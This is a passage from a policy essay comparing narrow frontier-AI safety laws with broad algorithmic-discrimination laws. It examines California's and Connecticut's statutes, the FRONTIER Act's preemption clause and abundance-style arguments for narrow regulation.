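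Testing is harder to share. A frontier developer might hire biologists to find out whether its model can help someone make a pathogen. Testing hiring software for bias requires comparing how it treats different groups of applicants, preferably with records from the employer that uses it. The two tests need different people and data, and passing one is almost no evidence of passing the other.

One important exception is a flaw in a general-purpose model, which can spread to every product that uses it. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested three openly available language models on more than 550 real résumés and 500 job descriptions, changing only the names. The models favored white-associated names in 85 percent of the tests and women's names in 11 percent. This was a laboratory study, so it doesn't show how often employers reject people this way. But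 if the developer fixed such a flaw, every employer using the model would benefit, including those that would never have tested it. The three models were much smaller than frontier models, so a duty limited to frontier developers would not have covered them.

Dropping the computing threshold would solve that problem, but the law would then cover thousands of companies instead of a handful. The shared-causes argument is therefore strongest for extending a few duties of firms that a frontier law already covers, and much weaker for combining a whole frontier law with a whole discrimination law.

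### Does one worry crowd out another?

Critics of narrow laws sometimes make the stronger claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI does now. In three survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants headlines about AI threatening humanity and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits, then asked how worried they were. Those who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Overall, participants were more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

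*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the distraction argument in steps, considering first whether discussion of existential risk makes politicians focus on the future, then whether that focus could displace work on current harms. It concludes that the evidence mostly doesn't support the argument, since attention to immediate problems has held steady and in some cases grown. That weakens the critics' case, though attention to present harms might have grown faster without the discussion of existential risk.

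The experiments also can't settle what happens in legislatures. A person can worry about two problems at once more easily than a committee can take up both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experimental result leaves open how institutions set their agendas and divide money, expertise and regulatory attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. Their claim is about powerful institutions, so a survey of the public could hardly refute it.

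### California's separate laws

A legislature can address these harms in separate bills instead of putting everything in one. California has passed a frontier law and, separately, a series of laws and regulations on other uses of AI. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, Butler (2025), who heads the privacy group EPIC, cited the state's dozen-plus new laws as the kind of "multi-pronged policy approach" the subject needs.

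Two of the main pieces are regulations. State Civil Rights Department rules against discriminatory automated decision systems in employment took effect in October 2025. The privacy agency's rules on automated decisions will apply to businesses from January 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice*. A companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and, every three hours, to remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to software. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed a law requiring chatbot operators to assess risks before release, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

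SB 7, the first "No Robo Bosses Act," would have required employers to notify workers and job applicants before using automated systems in almost any employment decision, and barred them from relying only on such systems to discipline or fire someone. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He agreed that unregulated systems could harm workers, but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools." He also wanted to see how well the two new sets of regulations worked first.

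A year later he signed a narrower version, SB 947. From July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. If it relies "primarily" on one, a person must check the result against the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. The employer can't use a result that the reviewer fails to corroborate or finds misleading. It must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags an employee for chronic absence. If the reviewer finds that she was on protected leave, the employer can't use the flag to fire her.

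That example is close to a real complaint. Meta employees alleged that the company chose people to lay off using biased AI tools that "disproportionately selected" those who had taken medical leave, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*. If that is true, a careful reviewer might have caught the problem by checking employees one at a time. But the quickest way to find it would be to compare how often the tool selects people who took leave with how often it selects everyone else, and SB 947 doesn't itself require the company to do that.

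Casual human review is also a doubtful safeguard. In another University of Washington experiment, published in 2025, 528 people chose between job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, they chose white and nonwhite candidates about equally often, but they followed severely biased recommendations about 90 percent of the time. SB 947 requires the reviewer to find support for the decision, not just glance at a score. Employers may not do this properly, however, and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies." An employer could therefore try to avoid the review by arguing that it didn't primarily rely on AI.

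SB 947's supporters gave up a lot to get it signed. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the law no longer covers hiring, promotion or job assignments. It protects employees but not independent contractors, and requires notice only after a decision. It therefore doesn't protect the hospital applicant from the earlier example. If the hospital is a nonprofit, the privacy agency's rules don't protect her either, because California's privacy act covers only for-profit businesses. Discrimination law still applies, but she can use it only if she finds out she has grounds for a claim.

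Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1018 was meant to close gaps like this. It was California's nearest equivalent to Colorado's 2024 act, and general duties have a poor record in both states. The bill would have required developers to evaluate software used in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and other important matters. Deployers would have had to notify people, explain decisions, and offer corrections and appeals. The Assembly passed it in June 2025, but it stalled in the Senate that September. Bauer-Kahan's 2023 version had died in committee, and she had narrowed the 2024 version to employment before shelving it.

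Meanwhile, smaller bills kept passing. Newsom signed SB 947 and 12 other bills the same day, PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports. Other 2026 laws bar clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment and education companies from training AI on student data. AB 1883 bans AI surveillance tools that infer workers' emotions, with an exception for safety. SB 951 requires layoff notices to state which jobs employers are automating and with what type of technology, so California's notices should be more informative than Connecticut's.

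Separate laws let sponsors come back with something smaller after a veto, as SB 947's sponsors did. But the scope of each law depends on a particular political fight. Unions campaigned for fired employees, while rejected applicants rarely know one another. Employers also face one test of whether they "primarily rely" on software and another, in the privacy rules, of whether it substantially replaces human judgment. A general law could use one definition for both, but California hasn't managed to pass such a law.

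### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

A patchwork of state laws also protects people only as long as Congress does not override it. A narrow federal law could affect broader state protections if its preemption clause covered more subjects than its duties did. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act is the clause to watch for this risk.

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its transparency and audit provisions repeatedly refer to catastrophic risk, so a state law on hiring discrimination would usually fall outside them.

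The word "new" could protect laws that states had already passed, or it could mean any obligation beyond the federal ones. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan supports the second reading, since it lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. A court might still give more weight to the words of the statute.

"Developer" also has a broad meaning in this section. It covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, for internal use or for others, except a company that is only a deployer. The definition has no computing threshold. The small company that sells ranking software to the hospital is a developer, and so is the hospital if it trains its own. The federal duties would apply to neither, because they cover only companies that train frontier models.

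This mismatch matters most in incident reporting. The bill bars state requirements to report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," a category that includes any material failure of a safety mitigation. Unlike much of the wording on transparency and audits, this ban isn't limited to catastrophic harm. Suppose a state required chatbot developers to report cases in which a safeguard failed and an adult user was hurt. The federal bill might block that rule without replacing it, because its own reports cover only theft of model weights, loss of control, certain kinds of deception and catastrophic harm. A court could avoid this by relying on the heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting," but it would be safer for Congress to add the missing limit to the text.

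Section 9(c) contains four savings clauses, which list powers the section leaves to the states:

- enforcing general laws that don't target AI developers;
- regulating how deployers and users use AI, including through civil rights, consumer protection and privacy laws;
- protecting minors from harm caused by AI;
- governing how state governments buy and use AI.

The last clause would allow Michigan to regulate a future MiDAS. The second applies only if the state imposes no substantive obligations on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release. A state rule requiring the software company to test for bias would fail this condition. The rule could still be valid, because Section 9(b) bars only rules in the three listed areas, but the company's lawyers would argue that Congress meant to reserve such duties for itself.

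Here is how the clause would probably affect five parts of California's law, on a plain reading of the bill as introduced.

| California rule | Likely result |
|---|---|
| SB 53's safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports | Displaced, if courts accept the sponsor's reading of "new" |
| SB 53's whistleblower protection | Mostly survives, since it isn't a disclosure, audit or incident report by a developer |
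| SB 947 on firing and discipline | Survives as a rule about using AI |
| SB 243 on companion chatbots | Rules for minors survive; annual reports on crisis referrals are uncertain for companies that build their own models |
| AB 2013 on publishing summaries of training data | Survives, unless a court treats the summaries as disclosures about catastrophic risk |

The last row shows how much the clause has improved since the Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded this bill. Saxena reports that Trahan's office named AB 2013 and parts of California's watermarking law among the rules that draft would have preempted. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI favors federal frontier rules and considered the draft the best framework yet proposed. But in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged it "net-negative as written" because it overrode so many state laws. The headline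 of Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) is overstated, since the June draft left general consumer protection and civil rights laws in place.

The July bill is harsher in one respect, because Section 9 has no end date, while the June ban would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it.

Savings clauses also have to hold up in court. The 203 state lawmakers who opposed the June draft warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" its preemption clause there, according to Broadband Breakfast. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC denied the commission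 had any such power. Federal officials are willing to make this argument without a new statute, so companies will make it too if Congress passes one.

Companies have a reasonable complaint about conflicting rules. Keith reports that at a December 2026 panel, Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, cited laws that require platforms to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Either a single national standard or an amendment to the conflicting laws could fix this, and neither requires Congress to remove a state's rules on incident reporting.

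Trahan's November 2026 rewrite would turn Section 9(b) into a floor. It isn't clear from her outline alone who would decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one, or how they would compare the laws.

SB 53 shows why it would be difficult for courts to compare state and federal laws as a whole. Its 15-day deadline for most incident reports is weaker than the federal bill's 72 hours, but its safety framework requirement covers some companies that the federal bill doesn't. California would require a framework from a frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent only $800 million on AI in three years. The federal bill as introduced would not, because the developer's spending is below $1 billion. Courts would have to decide whether wider coverage makes up for a slower deadline. Comparing the laws one duty at a time would be easier, since California could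 keep its framework requirement for that company while the federal deadline replaced the state's.

EPIC's Butler would go further and have Congress match the strongest state protections. Fiefia, the Utah Republican, would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. Neither man expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, according to Keith. Fiefia's division could work if the preemption clause were as narrow as the federal duties, but people would depend on their own legislatures for everything else. A job applicant in a state with no rules on hiring software would gain nothing from a floor or a savings clause, because both protect only laws that a state has passed or may pass later.

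## Does abundance reasoning favor narrow frontier-safety laws?

Klein's complaint doesn't by itself favor a frontier law that does nothing for this job applicant, even though such a law sticks to one purpose. Klein wants legislators to protect a project's main purpose from the goals around it, but people who argue about AI laws disagree about what the project is. It could be developing AI, preventing catastrophes, or making sure that software treats people fairly. A duty to test hiring software for bias is an obstacle to the first, a distraction from the second, and central to the third.

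### Who has connected abundance with AI laws?

No prominent writer seems to have called an AI bill an everything bagel. The nearest equivalent is a warning about President Biden's executive order on AI. Gradient Flow's *The White House’s AI Executive Order* doesn't use Klein's phrase, but it warned that trying to tackle everything at once "risks diffusion and overload."

Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, connected abundance with AI rules himself. In *From Paralysis to Progress*, written in 2025 while Congress was considering the moratorium on state AI laws, he credited Klein with popularizing abundance and complained that it had yet to reach AI policy. Neil Chilson heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, but his testimony to Congress doesn't mention Klein, and the institute's name is weak evidence that it shares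 Klein's program. Other writers make similar arguments about rules without mentioning abundance, so linking them to it is an inference.

The everything-bagel complaint fits data center construction better than it fits AI statutes. AI Now Institute's *Provide High-Quality, Stable, and Local Jobs* urges states to require data centers to provide child care to all workers, and suggests that states may also require hiring priority for groups such as women in construction. These resemble the conditions Klein criticized in the chip program. Someone could oppose them for his reasons without having an opinion on whether an AI developer should publish a safety plan.

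### If the project is AI development

1. AI will bring large benefits, and people gain from getting them sooner.
2. Legal duties on the companies that build or use AI delay those benefits.
3. The harm that a duty prevents is usually smaller than the benefit it delays.
4. Legislators should therefore impose as few duties as possible, whether a law has one purpose or ten.

Frazier comes close to this argument. He groups the audits in New York's RAISE Act with Colorado's reporting duties, although the New York bill concerned catastrophe and the Colorado one discrimination. He recommends a "strong presumption of procedure-induced paralysis." Neither duty had taken effect when he wrote, so he could not show that either had slowed anything. New York's final law has since left out the audits, and Colorado no longer requires companies to report discrimination to the attorney general.

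His evidence comes from zoning hearings and environmental reviews, which he says take an average of three years for certain projects. There, a builder can't start until somebody approves the project, and opponents can use the wait to block it. California's SB 53 doesn't require anyone to approve a release. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model, which applies only in an emergency, would be closer to a planning veto.

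Frazier also observes that homeowners crowd into zoning hearings while the people who would live in the new apartments stay away. In AI lawmaking, the absent people could be customers who would benefit from a product that never gets built, but they could just as easily be applicants whom software will reject next year.

The third premise is the hardest to defend. An apartment building approved without the Arts Commission's design review is probably no more dangerous to live in, but a model released without a test of whether it helps people develop weapons might be much more dangerous to everyone. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is tiny, as Chilson seems to, can still accept the premise. In Reason, he called the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "an extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress." But that is an objection to something close to a ban, and it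 doesn't show that the burden of writing a safety plan outweighs the benefit.

The second premise is also weaker for frontier laws than for broad ones. Chilson (2025), in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, argues that overregulation is the biggest threat to competition in AI because only the largest companies can afford to comply. He draws on the economist George Stigler, who held that established firms often shape regulation to keep out rivals. But SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue, which gives startups an advantage. Chilson also blames Biden's order for putting American AI on the wrong path, yet he reports that AI startups raised $131.5 billion in venture capital in 2024, when the order was in force. They might have raised even more without it, but the order doesn't seem to have deterred investors much.

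Chilson asks Congress to override restrictive state laws, shield developers from liability when others misuse their models, and create a "right to compute" that would limit government restrictions on computing power. But he also says that some of the more than 900 AI bills before state legislatures were "helpful and targeted."

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025) that regulation should be technology neutral, and that neither the states nor Congress should regulate AI as such. This argument counts more heavily against frontier laws than against civil rights laws. A ban on discriminatory hiring applies whether or not the employer uses AI, while a frontier law applies only to AI models, which it identifies by the computing power used to train them.

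### Outcome rules and sunrise clauses

Frazier supports regulating AI through laws that define measurable outcomes for safety, fairness and transparency and let companies decide how to reach them. For example, a rule for hiring software might prohibit discrimination and let employers decide how to prevent it. These laws would sit under a federal baseline that could override conflicting state laws.

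Colorado's original duty of reasonable care was the closest thing in the act to such a rule, but companies fought it harder than the notices, and the legislature kept only the notices of the two. Many businesses may prefer paperwork to being required to achieve a result they can't be sure of.

Outcome rules work even less well for catastrophes, since the state would have to wait for one before it could enforce the rule. Dean Ball gives an example in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. If someone used a model from Anthropic, which he values at $800 billion, to cause $5 trillion of damage, the company would be insolvent long before it had paid. Liability beyond the amount that would bankrupt the firm therefore adds almost no deterrence. This makes the case for requiring procedures in advance stronger for catastrophic risk than for hiring, though Frazier's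 presumption against procedure treats the two alike. Losses in hiring are small enough for a company to pay and frequent enough for a regulator to measure.

Frazier's later proposals, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, are more useful for someone designing a law. He recommends sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it, and sunrise clauses, under which it starts only after the regulator has shown that it can enforce it. He cites California's privacy agency, which missed its deadlines for writing rules. New York City's hiring-audit law is another good candidate for a sunrise clause, because the agency in charge barely looked for violations. However, a legislature that dislikes a law could use a sunrise clause to stop it from ever starting, by refusing to fund the regulator.

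Frazier would at least have legislatures review their AI laws regularly. Nine federal agencies analyzed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of 22 agencies found that they revised, clarified or removed text after 90 percent of their reviews. The same review requirement can therefore produce unread reports or real revisions, depending on who carries it out. None of these tools is a reason to prefer a narrow law to a broad one.

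### If the project is preventing catastrophe

1. Companies have too little reason to prevent catastrophes, so the government has to make them.
2. Legislators, regulators and safety staff have limited time and expertise.
3. Duties on unrelated subjects use up that time and expertise.
4. A frontier law should therefore leave unrelated duties out.

Ball is the clearest example of someone who favors narrow frontier laws for something like abundance reasons. He opposes "literally almost all AI regulation," including new laws on algorithmic discrimination, and wants to deregulate much of the physical world so that people can use robots and self-driving cars. He compares the growth of regulation to brush building up in a forest, which is close to Klein's claim that officials add goals and seldom remove any. But he supports rules on catastrophic risk, partly because of the insolvency problem and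 partly because he expects national security agencies to seize control of powerful models if nobody sets limits first. He proposes private institutions that stand between the state and the AI companies, similar to the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers.

The economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye reaches a similar position in *The high price of regulating AI*, published in the Washington Examiner. He tells Congress to "prefer narrow fixes to omnibus bills" and calls Colorado's 2024 act poorly scoped. Yet he would require public safety protocols, prompt incident reports and whistleblower protections from the handful of companies that train the largest models. SB 53 contains all three, although Laye wants a federal law to preempt state laws.

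Laye's other examples show that he uses "narrow" to mean both limited in purpose and precisely worded. He criticizes laws in Nevada and Illinois that restrict AI therapy, because their wording could discourage harmless tools for screening patients or directing them to help in a crisis. Each law has one main subject, so if he is right, the fault is a loose definition, which a legislature could fix without removing any purpose.

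A person can consistently want both faster growth and stricter rules on catastrophic risks. Frazier's second essay notes that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that works on such risks, planned to spend more than $100 million over three years to speed up economic growth and scientific progress. Like the people Klein wrote about, such a funder can want to remove rules in one area and add them in another.

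The argument's weakness is its claim that unrelated duties use up the time and expertise that safety needs. They do if the same staff or office has to handle both. But a bank's lawyers writing notices to loan applicants take no time away from biologists testing a frontier model, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule even though the high-risk rules in the same statute were delayed. Added duties might also lose votes for the bill, or gain them, as in the invented chamber.

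Even if all the premises are true, they only support leaving bias duties out of a frontier law, not opposing those duties in a separate bill. Ball and Laye oppose them there for a different reason, which is that they think existing law can handle most ordinary harms. That argument is weaker for applicants who never learn that software rejected them. Ball goes further in an earlier Hyperdimensional post, describing Colorado's law and similar bills elsewhere as a plan to use civil rights law "to create sweeping regulatory powers for state bureaucracies."

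### If the project is fair treatment

1. Employers, landlords and government agencies use software that sometimes wrongly denies people jobs, homes and benefits.
2. Discrimination law mostly relies on people to complain, and they often can't tell that software was responsible.
3. Duties to test this software and explain its decisions would prevent or correct many of the mistakes.
4. Those duties are therefore the main work of a law on automated decisions, and removing them defeats it.

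On this view, Colorado's 2024 act was not overloaded. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, describes it as focusing on one potential harm: bias and discrimination. The act covered many industries because banks, hospitals and landlords all make important decisions.

Civil rights advocates have also drafted their own bills, separate from any frontier rules. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*, report that a model bill from the Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights group, was the foundation for the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024. They found that it shares substantial language with 11 other bills in Congress and in states including Illinois and Washington.

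The claim that testing and explanation would prevent or correct many mistakes has the least evidence behind it. Such duties can fail even when they are a law's main purpose. New York City has required bias audits since 2023, but few employers have published one, and human reviewers often follow a biased recommendation instead of correcting it.

Someone who holds this view can use Klein's complaint to ask which duties prevent discrimination and which only produce documents about it. She might, for example, give up the public website summaries to keep the bias tests. Colorado's rewrite made the law less burdensome but dropped the required assessments, the part most likely to find a biased program.

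### Mixed positions

Third Way, a center-left think tank, is politically closer to Klein than Ball or Chilson are, but its agenda doesn't fit entirely within any of the three arguments. Sexton writes in *An AI Agenda for a New Era* that the greatest risk is failing to enable AI to help Americans. He wants looser permitting for clean energy, federal land for data centers and easier visas for skilled workers. Klein had looked in the chip program's terms for something like the visa proposal. Sexton also wants government agencies to prepare for rogue AI, and he supports a "right to contest AI" where bias could undermine civil rights, as in lending.

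The right to contest a loan decision requires less than a duty to prevent bias. It resembles the corrections and appeals that Colorado kept, and it would help a borrower who knows that software turned her down. Sexton makes 23 recommendations, but he offers them as an agenda, so Congress could make permitting easier without waiting to pass this right.

The table compares the five writers.

| Writer | Frontier duties | Bias duties | Link to abundance |
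|---|---|---|---|
| Frazier | Measurable outcomes instead of required audits | Measurable outcomes instead of required reports | Makes it himself |
| Chilson | Wants Congress to override restrictive state laws | Same | His employer's name and mission |
| Laye, in the Washington Examiner | Supports a few for the largest developers | Prefers to enforce existing law | Inferred |
| Ball, in Hyperdimensional | Supports them, through private institutions | Opposes new ones | Inferred |
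| Sexton | Supports security work and checks on models with the companies | Supports a right to contest decisions | Inferred |

Elected officials who favor building more housing don't agree about AI either. Scott Wiener wrote the 2017 California law that let Tahanan's builders skip the city's discretionary review, and later wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. In 2024, Jared Polis signed Colorado laws allowing more homes near transit and more backyard homes. He signed the state's broad AI act the same month, but urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, Workforce Bulletin reports.

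They also took opposite sides on the federal moratorium, which would have blocked narrow and broad state laws alike. Polis supported it, while Wiener, according to Fortune (2025), called it "truly gross" and said Congress was incapable of meaningful AI regulation. Their records can't settle what abundance implies, because Polis has spent two years trying to repair a law and has different worries from Wiener, who was trying to pass one. But the records do show that a politician can want fewer obstacles to housing without wanting fewer rules for AI.

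### Whistleblower protection

A single provision makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a frontier law forbids developers to punish employees who report catastrophic risks.

Whistleblower protection is a small burden for someone who wants to advance AI development. It delays no release and needs no approval, and Laye includes it in his short list of acceptable rules even though he wants light regulation. It is close to essential for someone trying to prevent catastrophe, because an employee may be the only person who can say that a company is ignoring its own safety plan. It does nothing for someone concerned with fair treatment unless the law extends it to reports of ordinary harms.

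Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that New York's narrow RAISE Act lacks whistleblower protections comparable to California's, while Connecticut's multi-purpose SB 5 has them. A legislator who wants to prevent catastrophes therefore can't assume that narrow laws will include these protections or that broad ones will omit them. New York's omission was not for lack of interest, since Assembly Member Alex Bores, who championed the act, stressed the importance of whistleblower protections in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*.

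The FRONTIER Act likewise dropped the whistleblower protection that was in the June draft, although a description of the draft quoted by Roll Call had listed that protection among the standards that belong at the federal level. If focus is measured by counting purposes, New York's law and the FRONTIER Act both rank above SB 5, but on whistleblower protection they do less for their own main purpose than SB 5 does.

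### Connecticut's SB 5

SB 5 as a whole is harder to judge, partly because Klein's complaint assumes that a project has a main purpose that its other goals can defeat. The act is better understood as several small projects than as one large one. MLex's *Connecticut Gov. Lamont signs AI legislation with chatbot, employment provisions* (2026) quotes an official statement that the bill balances protecting children with fair treatment of workers, among other aims. The bill's title mentions only online safety, although the bill also contains rules on hiring and layoffs.

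Someone who wants AI development left alone would dislike most of the act's chapters. But it also orders work on a regulatory sandbox and gives companies some leeway. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that until the end of 2027, the attorney general can offer an employer 60 days to correct a violation of the hiring rules before suing. The chatbot chapter exempts tools that do a single narrow task, unless their main function is discussing mental health. These details matter more to a small software company than the number of chapters does.

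Connecticut's law has one chapter relevant to catastrophic risk, on whistleblowers, and nothing indicates that the other chapters hold it back. It took effect on October 1, 2026, before the rules on companion chatbots and social media. It doesn't require a safety framework or incident reports. Senator Maroney might have obtained those requirements in a bill about frontier models alone, but Connecticut's record doesn't show whether he could have.

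The advocate of fair treatment has the most reason to be disappointed. The law does not address "algorithmic discrimination" (Holland & Knight, 2026) or require bias audits. She might have preferred a single-chapter law requiring employers to test their software.

Even the sponsors of Connecticut's large package evidently thought that some subjects belonged elsewhere. Governor Lamont signed a separate privacy act, SB 4, which sets up a registry of data brokers and regulates prices based on personal data.

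### Is a civil rights duty an add-on?

People who favor narrow laws often describe bias duties as extras. Critics reply that this assumes what is in dispute, because a duty is an extra only if the law's main purpose is something else. The everything-bagel argument includes no method for choosing that purpose.

Critics use loaded terms too. A critic of the June draft, quoted in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), called its lack of discrimination protections an "omission" that would leave people at risk of losing jobs, housing and health care. Anyone who calls this an "omission" assumes that a federal AI law ought to cover discrimination, just as anyone who calls such protections an "add-on" assumes that it ought not to. The test applied earlier to CalCompute, whether anyone would want a provision if frontier models posed no catastrophic risk, can show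 that a goal is separate from frontier safety but not that it is less important.

One way to rank the goals is by evidence of harm. A commentary published by JD Supra (2024) objected that neither the press release for Colorado's act nor the state Senate's deliberations had identified anyone who lost a job, home, loan or health coverage because of unlawful software. That is a fair criticism of the sponsors' preparation, but such cases existed, and the tutoring company iTutorGroup had settled one the year before. A rule that legislators should act only on documented cases would count more heavily against frontier laws, because their supporters can't point to a past catastrophe of the kind those laws define and have to argue from the size of a possible loss. That argument is reasonable, but anyone who accepts it can't require evidence of past harm for one kind of law and not the other.

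The objection establishes that bias duties are central to a civil rights law, but not that they belong in a frontier law. By the same reasoning, an advocate for fair treatment could regard a chapter on weapons tests as an add-on to her own bill. Representative Obernolte's approach to protecting children suggests a compromise. His June draft did not mention the subject, and The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* reports that he intended to protect them in separate legislation. Civil rights duties could also go in a separate bill, though this is a compromise only if someone works to pass that bill.

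It also matters whether the first bill blocks other ways to legislate. According to Route Fifty, the state lawmakers who opposed the June draft complained that it would override state laws on AI development without a federal framework "to replace current state protections." *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees* (Hester and Marcus, 2025) adapts an open letter in which legislators from several states had made a similar protest against the 2025 moratorium. The letter's signers included Maroney and Rodriguez, the sponsors of Connecticut's and Colorado's broad bills.

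The June draft was narrower than the moratorium because it left state laws on the use of AI in place, though not those on its development. If a frontier law imposes no duties on bias, a job applicant keeps whatever protection her state provides. She loses some of it if the law also blocks a state rule requiring developers to test for bias.
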